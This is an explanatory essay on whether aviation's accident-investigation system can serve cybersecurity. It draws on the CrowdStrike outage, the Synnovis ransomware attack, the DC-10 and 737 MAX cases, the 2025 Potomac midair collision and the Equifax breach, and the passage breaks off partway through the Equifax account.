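# Whether aviation's way of learning from accidents works for cybersecurity

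## The claim that security cannot learn as aviation does

Commercial aviation became one of the safest ways to travel partly by studying its disasters. Investigators work out in detail why an aircraft crashed, and manufacturers, airlines and regulators then change whatever contributed. Cybersecurity has no comparably thorough process, though engineers and academics have proposed one for years. Others think the method cannot work for security because break-ins, unlike mechanical failures, involve an opponent. The disagreement now extends to AI systems, whose failures can look like accidents, attacks, or neither.

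Dug Song, who co-founded the login-protection company Duo Security, has made a case for envying aviation that others in the industry repeat. Ross Haleliuk, a security writer who interviewed him, retells it in Venture in Security's *Stop comparing safety and cybersecurity, they have very little in common*. Song argued that a plane crashes the same way only once, or maybe twice, because investigators read the black boxes and find the cause, and the design of planes changes. Attackers, he said, breach organisations the same way over and over, and often hit one company many times for the same reason, which he called a "hamster wheel of pain".

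Song made the comparison with aviation on the podcast Inside the Network, as part of a longer complaint about the security market. He acknowledged that security is adversarial, since attackers break or bypass whatever a vendor sells, and likened it to the used-car trade, where buyers find out whether the product is any good only after they have paid. Haleliuk at first repeated the aviation comparison with approval in his summary of the episode for Venture in Security, adding that the industry does not learn. He later stopped using it, though he remained frustrated with the industry.

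### Haleliuk's four differences

Haleliuk's main argument is that safety controls address a problem that does not change. The engineers who design a seat belt have to consider a long but finite list of factors, such as speed, angle of impact, where the passenger sits and how tall the car is, and a test repeated under the same conditions gives the same result. Attackers, by contrast, look for gaps in the controls they meet and try one method after another until something works. Haleliuk writes that a security control often leads to a new kind of attack, whereas wearing a seat belt does not lead to a new kind of crash.

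He quotes Luigi Lenguito, founder of the security company BforeAI, who makes a similar point. Lenguito says safety means finding the root cause (the cause whose removal is supposed to prevent the failure from recurring) and fixing it, so that accidents tend toward zero. Security, he says, "does not tend to zero because the adversary is motivated to increase the harm".

The stakes also differ. Investigators spend so long on plane crashes because people die in them, while most cyberattacks aim at money. Haleliuk describes the typical breach as a nuisance to individuals and a cost of doing business to companies. This difference affects how willing society is to pay for investigations, but it doesn't settle what they would achieve.

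Haleliuk also points out that a seat belt is passive. It has no settings and works the same way for everyone who wears it. How well a security tool works depends on the customer's network, configuration and business processes, and on staff who keep making decisions about it. If they install it badly, it can make an attacker's job easier.

The remaining difference is standardisation. Legislators could require seat belts everywhere because cars of the same model are alike and physics is the same in every state. Company networks differ from one another and change all the time, so a measure that suits one may not suit the next. Standardising also gives companies shared weaknesses. Attackers who find a flaw in a popular VPN device, which gives staff remote access to a company's network, can break into thousands of networks at once.

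Most of these examples come from cars, and a seat belt is a finished control, whereas Song was talking about how aviation decides what to fix next. Haleliuk's argument applies to that process mainly through his point that attackers adapt. If they find a way around each fix, a better method of choosing fixes helps the defender less than it would help an aircraft designer.

### What the words mean

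The claim rests mainly on a difference in intent. Ivano Bongiovanni, in a comment that Haleliuk quotes, says that adverse events involve malicious intent in security but not in safety. *Safety*, then, is protection against unintended harm, such as harm from mechanical failure or human error, and *security* is protection against intended harm. A system can have either without the other, as when a car has excellent brakes but a door lock that any thief can open.

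A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to unintended harm, such as ice on a runway. A *vulnerability* is a weakness in a system that an attacker can use, and a *breach* is an unauthorised entry into a computer system or its data. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin's slides, *A Cyber NTSB*, are named after the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. They give the example of the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax, in which attackers used a known vulnerability in Apache Struts, a toolkit for building web applications, to reach personal data on about 150 million people.

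An *adaptive adversary* is an attacker who changes method in response to defences. The Equifax intruders planted about 30 web shells, small programs that let an outsider control a server, so they did not rely on the flaw in Struts that had let them in. The web shells stayed in place after Equifax patched Struts.

### A ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory

Intent easily distinguishes a stolen password from a cracked turbine blade, but the attack on Synnovis, which manages laboratories for hospitals and general practitioners in south-east London, is harder to classify. On 3 June 2024, Qilin, a Russia-based criminal group, attacked the company with ransomware, malicious software that typically locks a victim's systems until the victim pays. NHS England's *Synnovis Ransomware Cyber-Attack* lists services including five NHS trusts and primary care in six boroughs.

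The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reports that more than 10,000 appointments did not go ahead at the two worst-hit trusts. The Health Service Journal, which the BBC cites, counted nearly 600 incidents linked to the attack. Patient care suffered in 170 of them, with one case of severe harm, 14 of moderate harm and the rest low. King's College Hospital also confirmed that one patient had died unexpectedly. Its investigation found several contributing factors (conditions that make a failure more likely or worse but are not sufficient to cause it), including a long wait for a blood test result.

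Qilin told the BBC that it was sorry but "not to blame", and presented the attack as revenge for actions of the UK government. Nothing in the account suggests that it had a particular patient in mind. The definition works better if intent attaches to the act that starts the chain, because limiting "intended harm" to the final injury would wrongly place a death from ransomware outside security. Qilin meant to attack the laboratory's systems, so this was a security failure with consequences for safety. A doctor waiting for a blood result would have seen much the same delay after a power cut, and the hospital examined the death through a patient safety investigation.

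*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) collected 316 patient-level harms, 132 from 59 published studies and 184 from Reddit posts. The total includes both injuries and disruptions that clinicians judged risky, so it is more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a count of injured patients. The review also describes attackers moving from stealing data to deliberately disrupting care to press for ransom, and concludes that the boundary between cybersecurity and patient safety is increasingly blurred. Haleliuk accepts that ransomware has hurt hospital patients but thinks such harm is less widespread than some predicted.

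### A security update that grounded airlines

On 19 July 2024, a configuration file from CrowdStrike, a US security company, crashed millions of computers, with no attacker involved. The file was for Falcon, CrowdStrike's software that watches computers for signs of attack. Between full software releases, CrowdStrike sends Falcon small files that describe attackers' behaviour, so that customers can detect new techniques without waiting for new code. Part of Falcon runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine.

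CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a template and the code that supplied its inputs. The company had added the template in February 2024 to detect attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The template's definition called for 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. The mismatch stayed hidden because the tests and the first files CrowdStrike sent out used a wildcard for the 21st input. A wildcard accepts any value, so Falcon never had to look up the missing input.

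The file released on 19 July required a specific match in that field. CrowdStrike's validator, the program that checks such files before release, was written as if Falcon would receive 21 inputs, so it passed the file. On customers' machines, Falcon tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. It had no bounds check to stop it from reading memory past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike also did not stage the release by sending the file to a small group of machines first.

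Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows devices. These were less than one percent of all Windows devices, but they were concentrated in enterprises that run critical services. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days. Fortune (2024) reported that the airline expected to lose $380 million in revenue and incur another $170 million in costs.

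Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, scanned hospital networks from the outside and detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. They examined 1,098 affected services and classed 239 as patient-facing, including imaging and fetal monitoring systems. The results show that a programming error can reach the same parts of a hospital that a criminal would target, though such scans cannot detect whether staff found a way to keep working or whether any patient was harmed.

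Judged by intent, this was a safety failure, even though it happened in a security product. The missing bounds check was a hazard. It would also have been a vulnerability if an attacker could have exploited it, but CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* concludes that nobody could have used the flaw to gain higher privileges or run code remotely. CrowdStrike was assessing its own product, although it describes the analysis as peer reviewed. A similar mistake elsewhere in the code might have been both a hazard and a vulnerability.

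The CrowdStrike outage was not a breach in the usual sense, since no intruder got in. Delta's lawyers have stretched the idea by accusing CrowdStrike of "computer trespass", in effect entering its own customer's machines without permission. In 2025 a Georgia judge let the airline pursue that claim and one of gross negligence, according to Aviation News Online's *Delta can pursue lawsuit against CrowdStrike over IT outage*. The judge did not decide whether the claims are sound.

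Attackers did contribute indirectly to the outage. CrowdStrike sends these files out quickly because attackers change their methods, and its software runs in the kernel because that gives a good view of what attackers are doing. The same arrangement let one bad file do damage everywhere at once. Haleliuk's warning about standardisation applies even though nobody had attacked the tool, because many companies relied on it and went down together.

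CrowdStrike then responded much as aviation does after an accident. It published six findings with a remedy for each, including bounds checks, wider tests and staged releases, and said that this particular scenario could not recur. But CrowdStrike was investigating itself, although it also hired two outside firms to review Falcon's code.

### The argument in five premises

The following case against copying aviation draws on Haleliuk, Lenguito and the volume of attacks. Its last premise is also its conclusion.

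1. Aviation cut accidents by investigating failures and removing their causes. Bellovin, who wants security to copy aviation, agrees. He credits crash investigations, knowledge of root causes and contributing factors, and changes in design and procedure that the law made compulsory. The US aviation regulator's own figure, which Econlib cites, is a fall of over 95% since 1998 in commercial aviation deaths per 100 million passengers.

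2. This works because the causes do not respond to the fix. When engineers strengthen a part that cracked, they do not thereby give some other part a reason to crack.

3. Attackers do respond. If a company closes one way in, they look for another, and they may find it in the very control that the company has just added.

4. Attacks are too many to investigate each in depth. For health care alone, *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* gives a figure of over 1,400 a week worldwide, which counts attacks rather than breaches.

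5. So security needs different management from safety. For Haleliuk this means continuing to mature defences so that adversaries find their goals harder and harder to reach, with no expectation of finishing.

Premises 2 and 3 belong together because the contrast between them would stop fixes from accumulating in security as they do in aviation. Premise 4 is separate, and Haleliuk does not argue it. It would hold even if every attacker used the same unchanging trick, as long as enough of them used it. Someone could therefore reject the claim about adaptation and still doubt that security can investigate as aviation does, or accept that claim and think the number of attacks is manageable.

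The opposing view is that the adversary matters less than the absence of any system for learning. Bellovin, one of those who have proposed a cyber version of the NTSB, observes that outsiders rarely learn the details of an incident, that companies often try to hide it, and that many intrusions go unnoticed. Reports of near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not, hardly ever reach anyone who could use them. He writes that even for Equifax, we do not know when the intruders first got in or how they moved through the network. In *Moving Fast and Breaking Things*, Fiebig (2019) finds that the IT industry keeps falling for the same security issues. He wants it to adopt aviation's idea of safety by building systems that stay secure and keep working through any failure, whether or not an attacker is present. A cybersecurity policy scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet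 and Society also thinks it is time for the field to learn from air travel, which had a great many accidents of its own in its loosely regulated early days. People on this side can use Song's complaint to support their view, since an attacker who gets into the same company twice by the same route has not had to adapt.

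## How aviation investigates accidents and prevents repeats

The first premise is that aviation owes its safety record to investigating accidents and removing their causes. In the United States, the NTSB investigates, and a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decides whether anything has to change. The FAA writes the rules, certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control. According to Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work*, Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation in 1974 so that the board could examine the regulators along with everyone else.

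### From the crash site to the probable cause

An airline has to notify the NTSB of an accident at once and preserve the wreckage until investigators take charge of it. For a major accident, the agency sends a "Go Team" of specialists, each of whom leads a working group for one field, such as engines or air traffic control. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual* allows for more than 100 technical specialists on a large case. Teams at headquarters receive the two flight recorders, one of which stores the aircraft's movements and control settings and the other the sounds in the cockpit. According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, the FBI or local police take the lead if the event turns out to be a crime.

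Many of these specialists work for the organisations under examination. The NTSB does not have in-house experts on every engine and airframe, so it invites the manufacturer, the airline, the unions and the FAA to join as "parties". The NTSB's *The Party System* bars them from sending lawyers and requires their people to report to the NTSB. Each investigative group writes a factual report, which the parties check for accuracy before it goes into a public file. The parties take no part in the analysis that follows, but they may publicly submit their own view of the cause.

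A manufacturer that helps to investigate its own product has a conflict of interest, and the Arnolt Center's *Fly By* reports that this has raised doubts about the agency's independence. A review by the research organisation RAND, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), recommended strengthening the party process rather than scrapping it. The parties keep some check on one another. If an engine maker plays down a defect, for example, the airline and the pilots' union have good reason to object.

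The NTSB's staff then draft a report. The board's five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on it and decide the probable cause, the safety recommendations and any changes to the draft (NTSB, 2024).

The international rules for accident investigations are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, maintains. Annex 13 makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. The country where the crash happened normally leads, and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft can send representatives. NAAA's *NTSB Investigation Process*, a trade association's guide for agricultural pilots, cites the matching US rule, under which the proceedings have no adverse parties. US law also bars the NTSB's report from lawsuits for damages, although courts can use the facts that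 its investigators gathered. Victims still sue, but in separate proceedings. This separation is meant to make witnesses more willing to talk to investigators, because a mechanic who expects his statements to be used in court has a reason to say little.

Only a small share of aviation events are investigated in depth. The Arnolt Center counts more than 1,200 events a year for fewer than 100 investigators, and NTSB officials told it that they favour cases likely to produce recommendations for the whole industry. This selectivity is relevant to the premise that there are too many cyberattacks to investigate each one in depth.

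### From advice to a binding order

The NTSB can recommend safety changes, but it cannot make the FAA, an airline or a manufacturer adopt them. The FAA can compel action through an airworthiness directive, which it issues when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design. The directive lists the aircraft concerned, the inspection or repair they need and the deadline, and nobody may legally fly an aircraft that does not comply. A manufacturer can also send airlines a service bulletin recommending a change, but the bulletin is not binding by itself.

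That difference led to deaths with the DC-10, a wide-body airliner built by McDonnell Douglas. On 12 June 1972 the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew off over Windsor, Ontario. Air rushed out of the hold, and the higher pressure in the cabin pushed part of the floor down on the control cables beneath it. The crew managed to land in Detroit and nobody died. Investigators found that a ground handler had been able to force the door's handle shut even though the latches had not fully closed, so the door looked locked.

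Within a month the NTSB recommended a lock that could not be closed in that state, and vents to equalise the pressure above and below the floor. FAA staff drafted a directive, but the head of the agency agreed with the manufacturer to rely on voluntary service bulletins instead. On 3 March 1974 the same type of door blew out of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris. The floor collapsed, the crew lost control and all 346 people on board died. The manufacturer's records listed a modification to the lock as complete on that aircraft, but nobody had done the work. The FAA then made the changes compulsory.

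The binding order on the Boeing 737 MAX came quickly but required too little. Boeing had installed software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wing appeared to meet the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and the pilots' manuals did not describe it. On 28 October 2018, a faulty reading triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit helped the crew cut power to the motor that moved the tail, and they landed safely. The next day, a different crew encountered the same fault in the same aircraft but did not find the remedy, and all 189 people on board died.

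Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. It left MCAS unchanged while Boeing worked on a fix. In December an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people. Its crew had first cut power to the motor, as instructed, but could not move the tail by hand and restored the power. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors.

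Song's line about crashing the same way "once, or maybe twice" fits these cases only because it allows for a second crash. In the DC-10 case, investigators had recommended fixes long before the second crash, but the regulator had not required them. The Lion Air investigators had not finished when the second aircraft crashed, but the FAA already knew which system was to blame. Neither failure recurred once the redesigns were compulsory. The voluntary changes to the DC-10's door had not fixed its basic flaw. Almost 21 months after Windsor, a handler could still force the handle shut without the latches closing fully, so the 1972 recommendations were still correct in 1974. This illustrates the second premise, since people died because the fix was delayed, but the delay did not make the fix obsolete.

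How often crashes repeat also depends on how narrowly one describes them. In 1989, nine people died when a cargo door tore off a United Airlines 747 near Hawaii because of a different fault in a different lock. Midair collisions recur in the same loose sense. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) cites two from the summer of 2015. In both cases, the agency listed the limits of "see and avoid", the practice of relying on pilots to spot other aircraft and steer clear, as a contributing factor.

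### Learning without a crash

The Lion Air crew who landed safely had a near miss, and a full account of it might have kept the aircraft on the ground the next morning. A similar failure to share information led to aviation's best-known reporting system. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a hill in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same hill. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

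The FAA funds the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976. The FAA chose NASA because NASA has no power to punish pilots. Anyone in aviation can send in a report. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove the reporter's name and return the identifying slip as proof of filing. They publish the anonymous text in a database and alert the authorities to urgent hazards.

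The FAA also gives limited immunity to pilots who report breaking a rule within ten days. It may still record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must not have been found in violation during the previous five years. The immunity does not cover crimes or accidents. These conditions put into practice *just culture*, the principle that people can report honest errors without punishment but are still punished for recklessness. The FAA runs similar voluntary schemes with airlines for their pilots, and for its own controllers.

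In AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026), Warren Randolph, acting director of the NTSB's aviation safety office, says companies would not share data until they were protected from enforcement. He traces the government's cooperation with industry to a run of crashes in the 1990s, when accidents were almost becoming normal.

Flight-data monitoring can reveal problems that nobody noticed or chose to report. Airlines routinely download data from ordinary flights and look for events such as unstable landings or collision-avoidance alarms. A programme called ASIAS pools this data with voluntary reports and radar tracks, and the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research contractor, removes the names. According to the NTSB, ASIAS grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines.

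A *safety management system* is supposed to turn all this into decisions, so that an organisation can find risks in its own data and act before they cause an accident. The FAA requires airlines to have one and has one itself. It has four parts: a policy that assigns responsibility, a process for assessing risks before a change, continuous checks on whether the precautions work, and training and communication for staff.

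### How safe flying has become, and why

Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that airline passengers worldwide had a one in 350,000 chance of being killed per boarding from 1968 to 1977. For 2018 to 2022 they put the risk at one in 13.7 million, almost 40 times lower. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024, with 244 deaths on board. IATA left out two aircraft that were shot down that year because it classes those as security events.

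More people died the following year. The collision near Washington in January 2025 and the Air India crash at Ahmedabad in June killed 305 people aboard the two airliners. Annual totals swing because so few crashes account for them, so one bad year is weak evidence about the trend. AIN reports that Randolph sees the improvement in fatal accidents among small private aircraft "flattening out a bit".

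It is much harder to say how much investigation contributed to the long fall in the fatal accident rate. The insurer Allianz puts the US rate at 40 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959, when jet airliners were new, and below two within ten years. Most of that drop came before the NTSB opened in 1967, and all of it before ASRS. Another agency investigated crashes in those years, so investigation may still have helped, but jet engines also fail far less often than the piston engines they replaced. Simulators later let crews practise handling engine fires and stalls that were too dangerous to practise in the air.

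The safety gains from investigation are also hard to separate from those from technology. After the TWA crash of 1974, the FAA ordered airlines to install ground-proximity warning systems, which tell pilots that they are about to hit terrain. Engineers had already built the device, but the crash gave the FAA a reason to require it. Congress similarly required collision-avoidance systems after an airliner and a small plane collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986. The lives saved can't be credited clearly to either the investigators or the engineers, because the devices did little good until airlines had to carry them.

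It also helps that Boeing and Airbus build most large airliners, so a correction to one design reaches thousands of nearly identical aircraft. The drawback is that a design flaw also affects every aircraft of the type, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

The FAA reports that the risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. It credits a joint programme of government and industry "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", and does not claim to have separated their effects. I read the first premise the same way, with investigation as one of several causes. Investigation probably helped mainly by determining which fixes became compulsory.

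### Sixty-seven deaths near Washington

On 29 January 2025 a US Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls it the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001. *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (Francis, 2026) reports that the agency formed 13 investigative groups. The investigation took a year.

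NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy gave Congress the full analysis in February 2026. Her *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) describes a jet arriving from Wichita in the dark, its crew expecting to land on runway 1. About five minutes before the collision, the controller asked them to circle to runway 33 instead. That approach crosses the river's east bank, and Route 4, a published helicopter route, ran along the same bank. An Army helicopter crew was flying south on Route 4 with night-vision goggles for one pilot's annual evaluation.

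One controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters, with 12 aircraft on his frequencies 90 seconds before the crash. The tower had enough staff that night to split the two positions, but the supervisor had left them combined. Five aeroplanes were approaching from the south when the controller told the helicopter about the jet, and the word "circling" did not reach the crew. The helicopter's instructor replied that he had the traffic in sight. He asked for *visual separation*, which makes the pilot responsible for staying clear, and the controller agreed.

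Twenty seconds before impact, the controller again asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet, then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the instruction. Investigators could establish this because the helicopter's voice recorder captured what the crew heard, which they could compare with what the controller said.

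The jet's collision-avoidance system announced "Traffic, traffic" at about the same moment. The system can also issue instructions to climb or descend, but its designers had disabled them below 900 feet to avoid false alarms near runways. The jet's crew noticed the helicopter about one second before impact. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, above Route 4's 200-foot maximum.

Even a helicopter at exactly 200 feet over the shoreline would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach to runway 33. Under the Army's standard, pilots could stray 100 feet above or below their chosen altitude. Several Army pilots told the NTSB they believed that staying at or below the published height kept them clear of landing aircraft. The route's designers had not intended it to provide that separation, and the chart carried no warning that it didn't.

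### The warnings on record

The number of earlier close calls depends on what counts as close. The figures below come from the NTSB, and some of them cover the same events.

| Record | Period | Encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters |
|---|---|---|
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |
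| Radar: within 500 feet, on Routes 1 and 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 |
| Pilots' voluntary reports to airlines | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 |
| ASRS reports | 1988 to 2024 | 33 |
| Army near-miss reports for the area | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 |

The radar data behind the most quoted figure, 15,214 encounters, do not show whether the pilots had each other in sight and had permission to fly that close, so most of these encounters were probably routine by the airport's standards. The 85 closer encounters are harder to dismiss as routine, and they come to about two a month.

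Tower controllers had already understood the problem. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same place, and a working group of controllers proposed moving Route 4 away from the approach to runway 33. Members recalled repeating the proposal in later years and never being told why it was refused, though one remembered hearing that the route had to stay for government continuity or security. The NTSB could not find records of the requests or any reply.

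The group later asked the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, one of them where the collision would happen. The FAA's charting office declined in 2023 because its specification used the word only for places on the ground.

### Why nobody acted

No organisation outside the FAA could see much of the pattern. The Army did not monitor flight data from its helicopters, because a programme required by defence policy had never been funded. Yet of 523 helicopter flights through the segment of Route 4 where the collision happened, 260 exceeded the altitude limit at least once. The airline, PSA, reviewed its own pilots' reports but had no access to the radar data. Helicopter crews often did not know they had set off an alarm in another aircraft's cockpit, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

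The FAA had almost all of the data but examined it for the wrong thing. Its automated system flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. According to Homendy, staff reviewed these mainly for rule violations and classed none of them as a near midair collision. Collision-avoidance systems ordered pilots to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights near the airport, against 21.7 nationally. This common indicator also looked reassuring, but it missed encounters low over the river because the systems don't give those orders below 900 feet.

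Earlier shortcuts had ended well, which also hid the danger and gave people less reason to give them up. Controllers described a "make it work" attitude of relying on visual separation to keep traffic moving. An Army instructor admitted that he sometimes reported traffic in sight before he had found it, if he knew it was far away. The NTSB calls this drift the normalisation of deviance, a term from the study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster.

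Just culture had weakened in places too. Controllers said they were comfortable filing safety reports, and they filed many. But some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising problems, and one safety specialist would speak to investigators only once her retirement was final. At the public hearing, the NTSB separated FAA managers from their subordinates because it worried that the managers were influencing the subordinates' answers.

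The NTSB had also urged wider use of ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast, for years before the accident. In November 2024, the FAA replied to one of these recommendations that it would not pursue further requirements at that time. The collision happened about two months later. In a simulation of the accident, an alert based on ADS-B In reached the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact.

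The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* puts the FAA first in its statement of probable cause, for placing helicopter Route 4 so near an approach path, failing to review the route and failing to act on recommendations. It then lists the helicopter crew, the tower team and the Army. The Board approved 50 recommendations, having already issued two urgent ones on 11 March 2025. Three days after those, the FAA removed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from the charts, which controllers had been asking for since 2013.

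The chart's history slightly complicates the second premise. The FAA first published it in 1986, after an airliner and a helicopter nearly collided at the same airport. The NTSB had recommended a chart but did not choose where Route 4 ran. The route structure barely changed afterwards. Still, traffic grew, nobody checked whether the chart still worked as a remedy, and it became part of the setting for an actual collision.

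### Controls that depend on people

Haleliuk contrasts the passive seat belt with security tools that depend on configuration and skilled staff. Much of what keeps aircraft apart is more like those tools, in that it depends on skilled people. At night, visual separation over a city works only if a pilot picks out the right set of lights. When the collision-avoidance system issues a climb command, a trained pilot has to follow it at once, even if it conflicts with a controller's instructions.

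The tower's conflict alert gives many false alarms, a problem any security team would recognise. In the half hour before the crash, it sounded in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions. Homendy cites research estimating that 81 to 87 percent of such alerts are a nuisance, and that so many false ones can dull the response to a real one. That night, the controller reacted in about six seconds, and the helicopter crew gave his question the same confident answer as before.

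Several of the NTSB's recommendations therefore concern training. It wants controllers to practise spotting threats with an instructor every year, and Army crews around Washington to learn where airliners fly. Skills fade and staff leave, so the airlines and agencies involved have to keep paying for this training indefinitely.

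## What "root cause" means in a crash and in a breach

Lenguito describes safety work as finding the root cause and fixing it, but the NTSB often names more than one cause. Its finding on the Washington collision lists the FAA, the helicopter crew, the tower team and the Army. So whether the first premise is true of aviation depends on what investigators count as a cause.

Someone who calls something a *root cause* predicts that removing it will keep the failure from recurring. The NTSB's *probable cause*, by contrast, is a finding about one past accident and may have several parts. A *contributing factor* could not have produced the accident alone. People also use "root cause" loosely. For example, CrowdStrike's report on the 2024 outage has the phrase in its title but lists six findings.

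*Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021) reports on a workshop where more than 70 experts discussed a cyber version of the NTSB. It finds that looking for contributing factors works better than looking for a root cause, because aviation has eliminated single points of failure, meaning parts that can each bring down a whole system if they fail. The 737 MAX suggests that aviation has not eliminated all of them, since the plane's MCAS flight-control software relied on one sensor. The paper adds that security professionals often look for the "one thing" that led to an incident, and that the US Department of Defense and the Center for Internet Security, in their guidance, tell them to find root causes.

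### Chains, layers and control

The simplest model of an accident is a chain of events, in which each event causes the next. On the DC-10, the chain ran from the forced door handle to the damaged control cables. A fix breaks one link, and the lock and the vents that the NTSB recommended would each have broken a different one. *A Systematic Study of the Control Failures in the Equifax Cybersecurity Incident* (Kabanov and Madnick, 2020) considers such models adequate for systems of limited complexity, where causes and effects follow a simple line.

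James Reason, a British psychologist, pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes by the people at the controls. Others are *latent conditions*, such as a poor design or a management decision, that may exist for years without causing harm. In the Lion Air crash, the holes were in the sensor, the software and the manual. On the previous flight, the off-duty pilot had happened to act as an extra slice. Anyone who uses this model will want to close several holes or add another layer of defence.

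Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), starts from constraints, which are rules about what must not happen, such as two aircraft occupying the same airspace. Regulators, companies, managers, operators and software each have to enforce constraints on whatever they control, and they need feedback to know whether they are succeeding. An accident happens when a constraint is missing or unenforced, or when the people in charge are wrong about what is going on.

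An accident can happen even when every part works as designed. The remedy may be far from the crash site, for example in how a regulator handles complaints from controllers. CAST is Leveson's method for investigating accidents with STAMP, and a related method, STPA-Sec, applies STAMP to security.

### Where investigators stop

Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in medicine, rejects the idea of a root cause. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, he argues that complex systems have so many defences that only a combination of small failures can cause a catastrophe. Each failure is necessary but not sufficient on its own, so nobody can isolate one as the cause. He thinks people look for a root cause because they need something specific to blame. Kitchen Soap (2012), a blog on web operations, quotes a similar passage by Cook, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker and two others, which describes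 the conditions behind an accident as "each necessary but only jointly sufficient".

Dekker adds that investigators construct a cause rather than find one, because behind every event there is an earlier one and they have to decide how far back to go. Leveson makes the same complaint, and observes that investigators tend to stop when they reach an event that looks familiar or that they know how to fix, or when they run out of information.

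The choice is easy to see in a technique called "five whys," in which investigators ask why something happened, ask why about each answer, and judge when to stop. Knake and colleagues give the example of a programmer who writes a faulty line of code because the C programming language makes a certain operation hard to do safely. One workshop participant suggested that every such inquiry would end with advice to rewrite the code in a safer language. The report compares this to telling pilots not to fly in snow. Aviation's actual advice is more specific and includes how to de-ice an aircraft.

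In practice, a stopping point is good enough if it leads to a fix that works. Cook's own reasoning supports this, because if every failure in the combination was necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented that accident. Investigators can therefore choose among fixes by asking who could make the change, what it would cost and how many other accidents it would prevent.

Cook answers that the same combination of flaws is already very unlikely to occur again, because the flaws in a complex system keep changing. He also warns that remedies complicate the system and so create new ways for it to fail. Aviation's record is evidence against his first claim. The DC-10's door and MCAS each failed again in much the same way because the main hazard was still there. His warning about remedies has more support, since the helicopter chart involved in the Washington collision was a remedy for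 an earlier near miss.

### The Equifax breach as a chain of events

The fullest public account of how the intruders moved through Equifax is *Data Protection* (2018), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. GAO relied on Equifax's officials and on documents from the company and its security consultant, and did not check Equifax's security itself.

On 8 March 2017, a US government team published a warning about the flaw in Apache Struts that let outsiders run commands on a server. Two days later, unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems and found the flaw in its online dispute portal, where consumers upload documents to challenge mistakes in their credit files. They got in and confirmed that they could run commands, but took nothing.

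Attackers again got into the portal on 13 May, in what Equifax called a separate incident. They searched its databases and found unencrypted usernames and passwords, which they used to reach 48 more databases unrelated to the portal. They ran about 9,000 queries and took the results out in small portions over encrypted connections, so the transfers looked like normal traffic. Equifax didn't notice the attack for about 76 days. These details fill in some of what Bellovin said was unknown, but they don't show whether the people who got in in March were the ones who stole the data in May.

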